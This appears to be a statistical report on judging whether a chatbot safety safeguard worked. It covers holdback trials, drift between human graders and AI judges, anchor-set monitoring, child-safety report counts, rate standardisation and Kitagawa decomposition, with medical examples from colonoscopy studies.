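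The designs work best together. If the company runs a holdback group during the overlap month and has both teams grade both groups, it gets all four rows of the table that contain new users. For the old users, both teams can grade the stored conversations as they stand, which fills two more rows, and replaying those conversations with the safeguard on approximates the remaining two.

### Is it wrong to withhold a safeguard?

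If a company believes its safeguard prevents harm, withholding it from a holdback group seems to wrong those people, who never agreed to go without it to improve the company's statistics. In the invented example, the safeguard would have prevented about 83 unsafe conversations among the 13,900 ungated ones.

*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that if the main purpose of a staggered start is to measure an intervention's effect, the delay is ethically justified only under equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about whether the intervention helps. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, instead consider the design particularly relevant when people expect an intervention to do more good than harm. The equipoise requirement seems right. A common reply is that a staggered start denies the intervention to nobody, but a user who is harmed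 while waiting gains nothing from a safeguard that arrives later.

The same article accepts a staggered start when a phased rollout is inevitable, and this reply is stronger. If trainers can visit only two offices a month, most offices will have to wait anyway, and drawing lots is at least as fair as letting a manager choose the order. But a software filter can usually go live for everyone in an afternoon, so limited capacity justifies a staggered start only for the short period when engineers test it for faults on a few users.

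A safeguard's effect is often more uncertain than its designers think. The Nextdoor filter hid nearly all offensive posts but had no detectable effect on what people wrote, and a chatbot safeguard can do harm by refusing people who need help. A trial can also compare two versions of a protection instead of comparing protection with no protection. For example, everyone who triggered Ahmia's warning still got the link to the self-help programme.

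Stopping rules limit the harm to people left without the safeguard during the trial. Before it starts, the company sets the dates on which it will check the results and how large a difference on each date will end the trial and give everyone the safeguard. The early thresholds must be stricter than the usual one, because checking the data five times at the 5% level raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. Outside review should also come before the trial. Twitter reviewed its trial internally before it began and assigned a team to look for problems. Yale's ethics board approved the two Nextdoor studies nine and ten months after Nextdoor had started to enrol users.

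A holdback group is hard to justify when the harm is grave and rare. If a filter blocks instructions for a lethal poison, a holdback group small enough to be tolerable would probably include no such cases, and making it large enough to be informative might lead to someone's death. In that case, the company should give the filter to everyone and rely on replay and simulated attacks, even though neither can show how real users would respond.

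## Checking whether the graders or reporters changed

Companies often don't ask whether a safeguard worked until everyone has it, when it is too late to set up a holdback group. If they kept the old cases, they can still check whether the grading changed. They should do this before adjusting for the case mix, because that adjustment relies on graders to decide which conversations are unsafe and, often, which are high-risk.

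The chatbot company's new graders might define "high-risk" more narrowly than the old ones did. In the old sample of 5,000 conversations, the old graders labelled 3,000 as routine, 60 of them unsafe, and 2,000 as high-risk, 240 of them unsafe. If the new graders relabelled that sample and moved 500 of the milder high-risk conversations, including 25 unsafe ones, to routine, the unsafe rate would rise from 2% to 2.4% (85 of 3,500) among routine conversations and from 12% to 14.3% (215 of 1,500) among high-risk ones. Both kinds would look more dangerous, although the conversations are the same and the overall unsafe rate is still 6%. The share labelled high-risk would also fall from 40% to 30%, and an evaluator who adjusted for that fall would be correcting for a population change that did not happen.

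### Double grading

Double grading, as in the overlap month, gives every case two independent scores. The simplest summary is the percentage of cases on which the two graders agree, but this is nearly always high when unsafe cases are rare. Two graders who each marked a random 6% of conversations unsafe would agree 0.06² + 0.94² = 88.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

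Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Neither number shows whether a change of graders would move the metric. Here are two invented pairs of graders, each scoring the same 5,000 conversations:

| | Both say unsafe | Only the old grader | Only the new grader | Agreement | Kappa | Old rate | New rate |
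|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 200 | 100 | 100 | 96.0% | 0.65 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Pair B | 210 | 90 | 15 | 97.9% | 0.79 | 6.0% | 4.5% |

The graders in Pair A agree less often than those in Pair B, but their disagreements cancel out, so replacing the old grader with the new one leaves the metric unchanged. In Pair B, the same replacement cuts the unsafe rate by a quarter. Evaluators therefore need to report the direction of the disagreements as well as their number.

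Low agreement still matters, because random errors make real differences harder to detect and can hide an improvement. Some disagreement is unavoidable. When OpenAI had clinicians judge the same chatbot replies about mental health, the clinicians agreed on only 71–77% of them. High agreement doesn't prove that the graders are right, since two people can miss the same problem.

### Regrading the old cases

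The most important check for the chatbot company is to have its new graders score the old sample. Suppose they sort the conversations into routine and high-risk exactly as the old graders did, but mark 1.5% of the routine ones and 9% of the high-risk ones unsafe, instead of 2% and 12%, a bigger difference between the two teams than in the planning example. They would then mark 45 + 180 = 225 conversations unsafe, and the "before" rate would fall from 6.0% to 4.5%. The rate after the changes was 3.0%, so the apparent improvement would shrink by half, from 3 points to 1.5.

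If the two teams disagreed in the same pattern as pair B, the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from about 1.1 to 1.9 points. This is narrower than the interval for two separate samples of the same size, because both teams scored the same conversations.

The size of the remaining improvement depends slightly on which graders' standard the company uses. If the new graders also miss a quarter of what the old ones would have caught in the new sample, the old graders would have put the later rate at 4.0%. The rate would then have fallen by 2.0 points under the old standard and 1.5 points under the new one. Both are a fall of one third, compared with one half in the original figures. Either standard gives a fair comparison, but the result still combines the safeguard's effect with the effect of the new users.

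Graders shouldn't know which period a conversation comes from, because they may expect the older ones to be worse. The company can remove the dates and mix conversations from both periods in random order. It should also give the new graders the same information that the old ones had. If the old team could look up a user's earlier conversations and the new team can't, a difference in their grades may come from the missing history rather than a more lenient standard.

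A company that can't regrade all 5,000 conversations can regrade the 300 that the old graders marked unsafe plus a random tenth of the other 4,700, counting each conversation in that tenth ten times. The new graders then score only 770 conversations. Regrading only the 300 would exaggerate the change, because the new graders could remove unsafe cases but never add any. Pair B's new grader would confirm 210 of the 300, which suggests a rate of 4.2% instead of the correct 4.5%. The drawback of adding only a tenth of the others is that conversations the old graders marked unsafe will make up over a third of what the new graders see, which may shift their sense of what is normal.

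### The 1986 reading anomaly

School testing programmes face this problem whenever people mark essays or other written answers. Markers can become stricter or more lenient over the years, which researchers call rater drift. To detect it, a programme keeps answers from earlier years and mixes some of them into the current marking. If the old answers now get lower scores than they did the first time, the programme can retrain the markers or adjust the results before it reports that students have got worse.

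Consistent marking doesn't make scores comparable if the test itself changes. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US survey of what students know and can do, had this problem with its 1986 reading test. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reported that the data suggested 9- and 17-year-olds had become substantially worse at reading in the two years since the previous assessment, while 13-year-olds had improved slightly. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that these were apparently the first such abnormal results in the programme's 18 years, and that they delayed publication by at least four months.

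*The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) described several changes from the 1984 test, including a new definition of each age group, a single spring testing period instead of three points in the school year, and an assessment that covered four subjects. So the evaluated population and the test changed together. Education Week's *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (1988) reported that an outside panel blamed the design, but the 1984 and 1986 scores alone could not show whether the panel was right.

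NAEP officials used a "bridge" study to largely settle why reading scores appeared to fall between 1984 and 1986. In 1988 they gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to comparable groups of students. Because all of these students were tested in the same year, any gap between the groups had to come from the tests rather than from a real decline in reading between 1984 and 1986. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) sought to separate the causes of the drop. Education Week (1990) summarised the findings as showing that the change in the test's design was the most likely explanation. Zwick (1992) later wrote, more cautiously, that the apparent decline had resulted in part from changes in the order and context of the questions.

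A test question can become harder if students reach it later in the booklet or after different material, even if its wording stays the same. Similarly, graders' answers to "Is this conversation unsafe?" could change if a safety team moves the question from the top of the grading form to the bottom, after a dozen more specific questions. To test for this, the team can have the same graders score one random half of a sample on the old form and the other half on the new one. When NAEP changed the format of its long-term test in 2004, it ran the old and new formats in the same year.

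The officials investigated because they didn't believe the results, and they withheld the comparison with earlier years from the 1988 report until they knew more. A company whose unsafe rate suddenly halves has far less reason to be suspicious, so it is better to decide on the regrading before anyone sees the new figures.

### When the grader is an AI model

Many companies now use AI models, often called judges, to score their products' output. A judge can rescore thousands of old cases overnight. But its provider can also replace the model without telling anyone, and the company then sees its scores change for no visible reason.

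*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the product or the judge has changed. It uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of old cases that the current judge scores repeatedly. In Li's version, people have also scored every anchor. The judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor after every few new cases, for example every five. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores for them shifts, the judge must have changed.

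Two statistical tests run side by side. One looks for a fall in the scores of new cases, and the other looks for a shift in the anchor gap in either direction. Both work like a series of bets. To test whether the judge has become harsher, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the gap has fallen. Each rescored anchor multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(q − g)

Here g is the difference between the judge's score and the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and q is the average of g before monitoring began. The stake, λ, may depend only on past results. If the judge became harsher by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, g would fall by 0.05. With λ = 1 and no noise, wealth would then grow by 5% per anchor and pass 100 after 95 anchors.

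If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, and the gambler's wealth has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, no matter how often anyone checks. Li's main experiment used five scoring scales and tested each for a rise and for a fall, so it had ten gamblers. Raising an alarm when any of them reached 100 therefore kept the total risk of a false alarm at or below 10%.

A changed judge can set off both alarms, because it scores both the anchors and the new cases. Li's rule attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm goes off first, or if it follows the other alarm within a set number of cases, called the guard window. If the window passes without an anchor alarm, the rule attributes the change to the system. A longer window gives the anchor alarm more time to go off, but the team has to wait longer before it can conclude that the product got worse.

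Li tested this on streams of 1,200 chatbot answers, with 200 anchors and a change after the 300th answer. In one experiment, the judge silently switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most scales. The anchor test detected the switch in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 further answers. With only 50 anchors, and one rescored every 20 answers, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs. On a second dataset, made up of summaries, the test with the larger anchor set detected it in 50 of 60 runs.

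Li compared the anchor test with what he calls the industry's default method, which repeats an ordinary 5% significance test on the most recent scores every time a new one arrives. The default method raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, while the anchor test did so on 2 of 60. The default method has the same flaw as checking a trial's results repeatedly without stricter thresholds.

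The 60 out of 60 result is good evidence that anchors can detect a change of judge, but weak evidence that the rule can distinguish a changed judge from a changed product. The test on new cases looks only for falling scores, so a more lenient judge was very unlikely to trigger it. Li therefore also told the original judge to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when unsure between two. This lowered the scores of new answers. The rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs with a guard window of 300 answers, and in 91 of 120 with a window of 50.

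In half of those 120 runs the product had also got worse. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those runs, because scores from a changed judge can't be trusted to show a change in the product. That is reasonable for an alarm system, but a company that changed its judge and its safeguard together still wouldn't know what effect the safeguard had. To find out, it has to score old and new cases with the same version of the judge.

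For a before-and-after comparison, a more lenient judge is the greater danger because it creates a false improvement. An alarm that responds only to worsening scores will miss it. The anchors therefore need a test for score changes in either direction, as in Li's design.

### Three ways a new judge can differ

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ask what exactly changes when a newer model takes over as judge. They had old and new versions from three families of AI models score 348 machine-learning research proposals. Anyone can download these models, so the old versions remained available. In simplified form, they write a judge's score for a proposal as

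score = g(w · z + b)

where z stands for the proposal's qualities, such as soundness and novelty, w for the weight the judge puts on each quality, b for its general generosity, and g for the step that turns the result into a mark. A new version can change any of the last three, and each change needs a different remedy.

If only b changes, the *origin* of the scale has moved. The judge is stricter or more lenient across the board but still ranks the proposals the same way, so the team can calibrate by converting old scores to the new scale with a formula fitted to the anchors. If w changes, the *order* of the proposals changes too. Two proposals with the same old score may deserve different new ones, so no formula can convert the scores, and the team has to rescore the old cases. If g becomes too flat, the judge loses *resolution* and gives almost everything the same mark. Rescoring with such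 a judge is pointless, and the team should not use it.

The table shows the average shift in standard deviations (SD), first on 48 anchors and then on the wider pool of proposals. It also shows how much of the top 30% changed under the new version.

| New version | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Top 30% replaced | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | Origin |
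| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% | Order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | Resolution |

Some proposals would have dropped out of the top 30% even if the same version had scored them twice. Zhang and Yang estimate that changing versions added 12 percentage points to this turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Their labels are also less clean than the model behind them. A formula fitted to enough proposals could correct Qwen's average, but a formula accounted for less than 8% of the variation in score changes across individual proposals.

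The new Mistral gave 93% of the wider pool the same score. Someone reading its comments would probably not have noticed, because it still wrote a specific justification for each proposal and, when asked only to list defects, found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones. It also judged computer code normally, so a judge that passes a check on one product may fail on another.

A judge's agreement with itself doesn't show that its grading stayed the same between versions, either. When Zhang and Yang repeated the same prompts, weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was between 0.86 and 0.93. A team that looked only at that figure would have thought its grading reliable and missed the shift between versions.

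Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls before a new version of the judge scores anything that matters. The team first looks for a loss of resolution, such as more than half of all scores falling on one value. It then checks whether the two versions agree with each other on the ranking of the anchors less than each version agrees with itself when it scores them twice. It considers calibration only if neither check finds a problem. They set the thresholds after seeing part of their data, so the thresholds are a proposal and not a tested standard.

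The same distinctions apply to a plain "safe or unsafe" label. A new judge might flag fewer scams and more bad medical advice but still mark 6% of the old sample unsafe, so the overall rate would not show the change. If the safeguard was meant to stop bad medical advice, the stricter standard could mask a real improvement. Comparing which conversations each judge flags, not just how many, would reveal this.

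### When the anchors no longer resemble the cases

The Gemma result is a warning for anyone whose users have changed along with the graders. The new version looked 0.30 SD stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 SD stricter on the wider pool, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.26, so it might have been no stricter there. The anchors were no older than the other proposals, but Zhang and Yang had assembled them to be a quarter clean, a quarter flawed and the rest ordinary, so they didn't represent the pool.

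The new Gemma was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of proposals in the pool, but 0.20 SD more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest. Its average shift therefore depends on the mix of proposals it scores. On these figures, it would be about 0.06 SD stricter on average if the three groups were equally common, but about 0.14 SD more lenient if strong proposals made up 60% and the other groups 20% each. In the second case, correcting the scores for the extra strictness seen on the anchors would increase the error.

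The anchor estimate for Gemma was imprecise (its interval runs from 0.01 to 0.61), so part of the gap between 0.30 and 0.11 may be due to chance. Anchors can also underestimate the difference between graders. When Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the newer model was 0.45 SD stricter on the anchors but 0.73 SD stricter on the pool.

The chatbot company's old sample comes entirely from before the free tier. Its new graders may judge the earlier customers' conversations almost as the old graders did, but be more lenient with the free users, who write in other languages or ask for other things. Regrading the old sample can't reveal that, so the company also needs both teams to score a sample of new conversations. This is easy during an overlap month and hard afterwards. If the old graders have left, the company could hire a few of them back for a week. If the grader is an AI judge,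 the company can use the old version if the provider still offers it.

If neither is possible, a panel of outside experts can score random samples from both periods, shuffled together, using one written standard. The company can compare the panel's rates for the two periods without needing the original scores. The old anchors are still worth keeping because they show how the grading of familiar cases has changed over the years.

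### When reporting capacity changes

Regrading only works on stored cases. It can't recover incidents that nobody noticed at the time, and many safety metrics are counts of what a company noticed and reported. One example is the number of reports of suspected child sexual exploitation that OpenAI sends to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports.

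| January–June | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Park (2024), OpenAI's head of policy for the US and Canada, gave the first year's figures in a letter to two US senators. The 2025 figures come from an OpenAI child-safety report, and the 2026 figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Reports rose 79-fold between the first two periods and another 69% the following year.

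According to Lega Nerd's *ChatGPT, gli abusi sui minori cominciano ad essere un problema per OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI warned against reading the first jump as a matching growth in illegal content. The company cited large investments in detection and moderation, new features for uploading images and files, and a fourfold increase in weekly ChatGPT users within a year. In a TechStory article, an OpenAI spokesperson explained that the investments included more capacity to review and act on reports. In this report's terms, the graders changed, the evaluated population grew, and new kinds of cases appeared, all within about a year.

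The explanation is plausible, and part of it can be roughly checked against the figures. If the number of users quadrupled, user growth accounts for a factor of 4 in the 79-fold rise in reports, which leaves reports per user about 20 times higher. Pieces of content rose only 23-fold, or about sixfold per user, because the average report contained 3.4 pieces in 2024 and about one in 2025. OpenAI also counts follow-up reports on serious cases, and may report the same image more than once if it turns up in several accounts. It has not published anything that shows how much of the remaining sixfold or 20-fold rise came from each of better detection, image uploads, and more attempts at abuse per user.

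OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) shows how strongly the number of reports depends on the detectors. Software compares uploads with known abusive images and searches for new ones, and human experts review a case only after a classifier has flagged it. OpenAI reports attempts as well as successful uploads, including requests the model refuses. A rise in reports can therefore mean that more people tried to misuse ChatGPT, or that OpenAI caught more of those who did, which would be an improvement in safety even though the metric looks worse.

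Reporting rules also affect the totals. Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline report says about child safety* notes that reports from all companies fell by 43% in 2024, from 36.2 million to 20.5 million. But some of the 2024 reports bundled several incidents, and counting the incidents separately gives 29.2 million, so bundling accounts for more than half of the apparent fall. A 2024 law required online platforms to report child sex trafficking for the first time, and NCMEC recorded a 323% rise in such reports in 2025.

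Evaluators can ask for numbers that depend less on capacity. Reports per million uploads would remove the effect of growth, though not of better detection. Counting matches against a list of known images, fixed at the start of the first period, would hold that part of detection constant. Like an anchor set, the list would become less useful as offenders move on to new material. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged content would show how much the company misses, but abuse is so rare that the sample would have to be huge.

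Another option is to double grade by machine, running the old and new detectors on the same uploads. OpenAI did something like this with a new image classifier. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that, in early internal tests, the classifier reduced the number of images needing review by 48% while identifying roughly as many abusive images as the existing system. This suggests that the switch alone should not change the count of identified abusive images much, but the comparison can't show how many both systems missed.

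OpenAI announced the classifier on 16 November 2026, along with on-screen warnings and 24-hour suspensions for users who try to generate child sexual abuse material (The Indian Express, *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, 2026). If reports fall in the first half of 2027, the warnings may have deterred people or replaced some reports. The new classifier may also perform differently in use than it did in tests. OpenAI could check whether the classifier contributed to the fall by keeping the old one running on the same uploads for a few months and publishing both counts.

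## Removing the effect of a changed population

After regrading, the chatbot company's rate still falls from 4.5% to 3.0%, and the free users' easier questions may explain the entire fall. Demographers have the same problem when they compare death rates. A town of mostly pensioners will have a higher death rate than a student town, however good its hospitals are.

### Standardisation

Evaluators begin by stratifying the cases, which means sorting them into groups, or strata, that differ in how often things go wrong. They can then compare routine conversations with routine ones, and high-risk with high-risk. These are the company's figures with the new graders' scores for both periods:

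| Kind of conversation | Share before | Share after | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60% | 80% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| High-risk | 40% | 20% | 9% | 9% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

Neither kind of conversation became safer. Only their shares changed.

With two strata anyone can see this at a glance, but with twenty it helps to have a single number. Direct standardisation recomputes both rates as if the case mix had been the same in both periods:

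standardised rate = Σ wₖ rₖ

Here rₖ is the unsafe rate in stratum k, wₖ is that stratum's share of a chosen standard population, and Σ sums over all strata. The weights are the same for both periods, so only the rates can change the result. If the company uses its old case mix as the standard, the earlier rate stays at 4.5% and the later one becomes 0.60 × 1.5% + 0.40 × 9% = 4.5%. The whole 1.5-point fall came from the change in case mix, and the safeguard had no effect.

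The best estimate of the safeguard's effect is zero, but with 5,000 conversations per period, the 95% interval for the standardised difference runs from about −0.9 to +0.9 points. A safeguard that prevented one unsafe conversation in ten could therefore easily go unnoticed.

If the company had standardised to the old mix without the regrading, it would have found a fall from 6.0% to 4.5% and credited its safeguard with a drop of 1.5 percentage points that more lenient graders had caused.

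The choice of standard can change the estimated effect. If the safeguard had cut the high-risk rate from 9% to 6% and left routine conversations alone, its effect would have been 1.2 percentage points with the old mix and 0.6 with the new one. The old mix suits a company that wants to know what the safeguard would have done for its earlier users, and the new mix suits one deciding whether to keep it for its current users.

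### Kitagawa's decomposition

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a way to split the difference between two rates in 1955. One part comes from the change in mix and the other from the change in the rates themselves. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula, which in slightly different notation is:

- mix part = Σ (s₁ₖ − s₀ₖ) × (r₀ₖ + r₁ₖ) / 2
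- rate part = Σ (r₁ₖ − r₀ₖ) × (s₀ₖ + s₁ₖ) / 2

Here s is a stratum's share and r is its rate, and 0 marks the earlier period and 1 the later one. The mix part multiplies each change in share by the average rate, and the rate part multiplies each change in rate by the average share. The two parts always add up to the observed change. On the regraded figures, the mix part is 0.20 × 1.5 − 0.20 × 9 = −1.5 points, and the rate part is zero.

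The formula needs only the shares and rates, not the individual cases. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that this is useful when privacy is a concern. A company could publish the eight numbers in the table's first two rows, and outsiders could check its arithmetic without reading any conversations.

Economists more often use the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a regression method first applied to wage gaps. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of it, in which outcomes are yes-or-no and cases are sorted into categories. Regression is more convenient when there are many variables, because Kitagawa's method soon becomes hard to calculate by hand.

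A decomposition measures how much a factor contributed to a change in a rate, whereas an ordinary regression measures how well the factor predicts individual outcomes. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives the example of poverty. Race may explain much of the difference between who is poor and who isn't, yet contribute little to the change in the poverty rate between two years, because the racial mix hardly changed. Similarly, the topic of a chatbot conversation might predict very well whether it will turn out unsafe, but topic doesn't explain why the unsafe rate fell unless the mix of topics changed too.

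### The split depends on the order

On the original grades, the rate fell from 6.0% to 3.0%, and both the users and the graders had changed. If the company removes the change in user mix first, applying the old graders' rates to the new shares gives 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 12% = 4.0%, so the change in users accounts for 2.0 points and the change in graders for 1.0. If it removes the change in graders first, as it did by regrading, the rate goes from 6.0% to 4.5% and then to 3.0%, so each change accounts for 1.5 points.

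| Order | Owed to case mix | Owed to graders |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |
| Graders first | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Average of the two | 1.75 points | 1.25 points |

The results differ because the new graders were more lenient mainly with high-risk conversations, which were more common in the old mix.

Applying Kitagawa's formula to the original grades gives the bottom row. Kitagawa also worked out a three-part version, which attributes 2.0 points of the fall to the change in mix at the old grades and 1.5 points to the change in graders at the old mix, then subtracts 0.5 points because those two figures count part of the fall twice.

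The average is a sensible convention if someone needs a single figure, but it is no more correct than either order. It corresponds to a population that is 70% routine, which the company never had. Reporting both orders is more honest and takes one extra line. Three changes can be ordered in six ways, but if this safeguard had no effect in either stratum, its estimated effect is zero in all six.

### Simpson's paradox

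A changed mix can do more than exaggerate an improvement. Here the company's shares change as before, but both kinds of conversation become more dangerous:

| Kind of conversation | Share before | Unsafe before | Share after | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60% | 2% | 80% | 2.5% |
| High-risk | 40% | 12% | 20% | 13% |
| All | 100% | 6.0% | 100% | 4.6% |

The overall rate falls by almost a quarter even though the product gets worse for both routine and high-risk users. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Standardising the later rate to the old mix of users gives 0.60 × 2.5% + 0.40 × 13% = 6.7%, which reveals the decline in safety.

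Something similar happened in a Norwegian trial. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed doctors who examined the bowel with a camera, first without an AI tool that marks possible polyps (growths in the bowel), then with it, then without it again. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more rose from 31.9% in the first phase to 36.3% in the last. Yet only two of the seven had improved, while three had got worse and two were essentially unchanged.

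The two who improved had above-average rates from the start, and their share of the group's examinations rose from 26% to 51%. If each doctor had kept the same share of the work, the later rate would have been 30.1%, slightly lower than at the start. Kitagawa's formula, with a stratum for each doctor, attributes +5.1 points to the change in who did the examinations and −0.6 points to changes in the doctors' own rates. Some of these rates are very imprecise, since three of the doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. But Pedersen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a statistical model that allowed for differences between doctors. The odds of finding a polyp were 1.03 times their earlier value (95% interval 0.79 to 1.34).

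### When adjustment misleads

The verdict on the chatbot company's safeguard assumes that the new users' high-risk conversations were as risky as the old users' had been, and the company can't test this with its figures. Perhaps the free users try harder to get forbidden answers, and 10% of their high-risk conversations would have gone wrong without the safeguard. The recorded 9% would then mean that the safeguard prevented a tenth of those failures. But if free users are mostly curious, perhaps only 8% would have gone wrong without the safeguard, in which case it increased the failure rate.

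Finer strata reduce this problem, because conversations that share a topic, a language and a type of account are more alike than conversations that share only the label "high-risk". But the number of conversations in each stratum falls quickly as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 strata, so a sample of 5,000 conversations would average fewer than five per stratum.

Some strata will be empty in one of the periods. If nobody wrote to the chatbot in Portuguese before the free tier, there is no earlier rate for Portuguese conversations. This does not matter if the old mix is the standard, because Portuguese then has a weight of zero, but it is a serious gap if the company wants to know the effect on its present users. The company can merge Portuguese with Spanish and assume that the two are alike, or it can compare only the languages that appear in both periods and state this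 limit. A regression will fill the gap by extending a pattern from the other strata. This is also an assumption, but it is easy to overlook because the output looks complete. Hospitals have a similar difficulty when a new owner takes over and a whole type of patient disappears from the records.

New graders may also assign the categories differently, as in the earlier example, where they relabelled 500 high-risk conversations as routine. Standardising those figures to the old 60/40 mix gives 0.60 × 2.4% + 0.40 × 14.3%, or about 7.2%, which would make an unchanged 6.0% look like a deterioration. The same people should therefore label both samples. Categories that need no judgement, such as language or type of account, are even safer.

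Standardisation can also hide a real improvement when the intervention itself changes how conversations are categorised, and this problem is harder to notice. Suppose the company never opened a free tier, kept its old graders, and added a safeguard that steers half of the 2,000 high-risk conversations to a harmless subject at the first message. None of those 1,000 turns out unsafe, and the graders label them routine because nothing risky happened in them. The sample now has 4,000 routine conversations, 60 of them unsafe (1.5%), and 1,000 high-risk ones, 120 of them unsafe (12%). The overall rate has fallen from 6.0% to 3.6%, entirely because of the safeguard. Standardised to the old mix, the later rate is 5.7%, so the adjustment hides seven-eighths of the improvement. The company could avoid this by sorting conversations on something the safeguard can't affect, such as the user's first message.

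### Does AI assistance erode endoscopists' own skill?

Some doctors worry that endoscopists who get used to AI marks on the screen will look less carefully when the tool is off. The usual metric is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. This rate depends on how well the endoscopist looks and on how many of the patients have adenomas, so a change of patients can look like a change in skill. Two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether the worry is justified.

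*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months or so before AI tools arrived and the three months after. It included only the 19 endoscopists who worked in both periods, all of them highly experienced, so newcomers can't explain the result. Detection without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

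The share of men among the patients rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, and the median age fell from 62 to 59. Endoscopists found adenomas in 30.2% of the men and 22.6% of the women, so the extra men should have raised the rate by about 0.6 percentage points. Adenomas are much more common after 60, so the lower age should have lowered it. These shifts partly cancelled out, and adjustment hardly changed the result. Before adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.70 times the earlier odds. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the ratio was 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89).

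Age, sex and alarm symptoms can't explain the fall, but patients also differ in other ways, including the reason for their colonoscopy, which the records did not give for more than a third of them. In the Norwegian trial, doctors found polyps in 55% of patients who came for a check after earlier polyps or cancer, and in 28% of those who came because of symptoms. For that difference alone to lower detection by 6 percentage points, the share of follow-up patients would have to drop by more than 20 points. That seems too large a drop to be explained by the patients whose reason was not recorded, especially as the recorded share of follow-up patients rose slightly.

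The number of diagnostic colonoscopies also grew from 795 to 1,382, counting the 734 done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025) that a heavier workload could have lowered detection through haste or fatigue. However, the endoscopists may have been no busier than before, because these totals exclude screening colonoscopies. Poland had suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, within six weeks of the tools' arrival, and according to Budzyń and colleagues the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients would otherwise have waited longer, and nobody knows how many adenomas they had.

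Another criticism is that the patients who later had colonoscopies without AI were a selected group. If doctors had used the tool on the patients most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer of them. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that the study doesn't make clear whether all of these later patients were randomly assigned to go without AI. The centres were in a trial that switched the tool on and off automatically by date, so doctors had little room to choose which patients it was used on, although a scheduler who knew the dates could have booked patients selectively.

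The published figures also limit how much such selection could matter. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 later patients they examined with AI, and in 24.0% of the two later groups combined. Moving patients between the groups could not have changed the combined rate unless the tool itself affected detection. If the tool does not reduce detection, the combined rate without it would have been at most 24.0%, so selection can account for at most 1.6 of the 6.0 points.

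The low rate with AI is hard to explain simply, because endoscopists found fewer adenomas with the tool than they had found without it a few months earlier. The patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists' attention may have slipped so far that the tool made up for only part of the loss. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 and 0.063). This slightly favours the second explanation, since healthier patients should have had fewer of those too, but the numbers are too small to settle it. Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as hypothesis-generating in their reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

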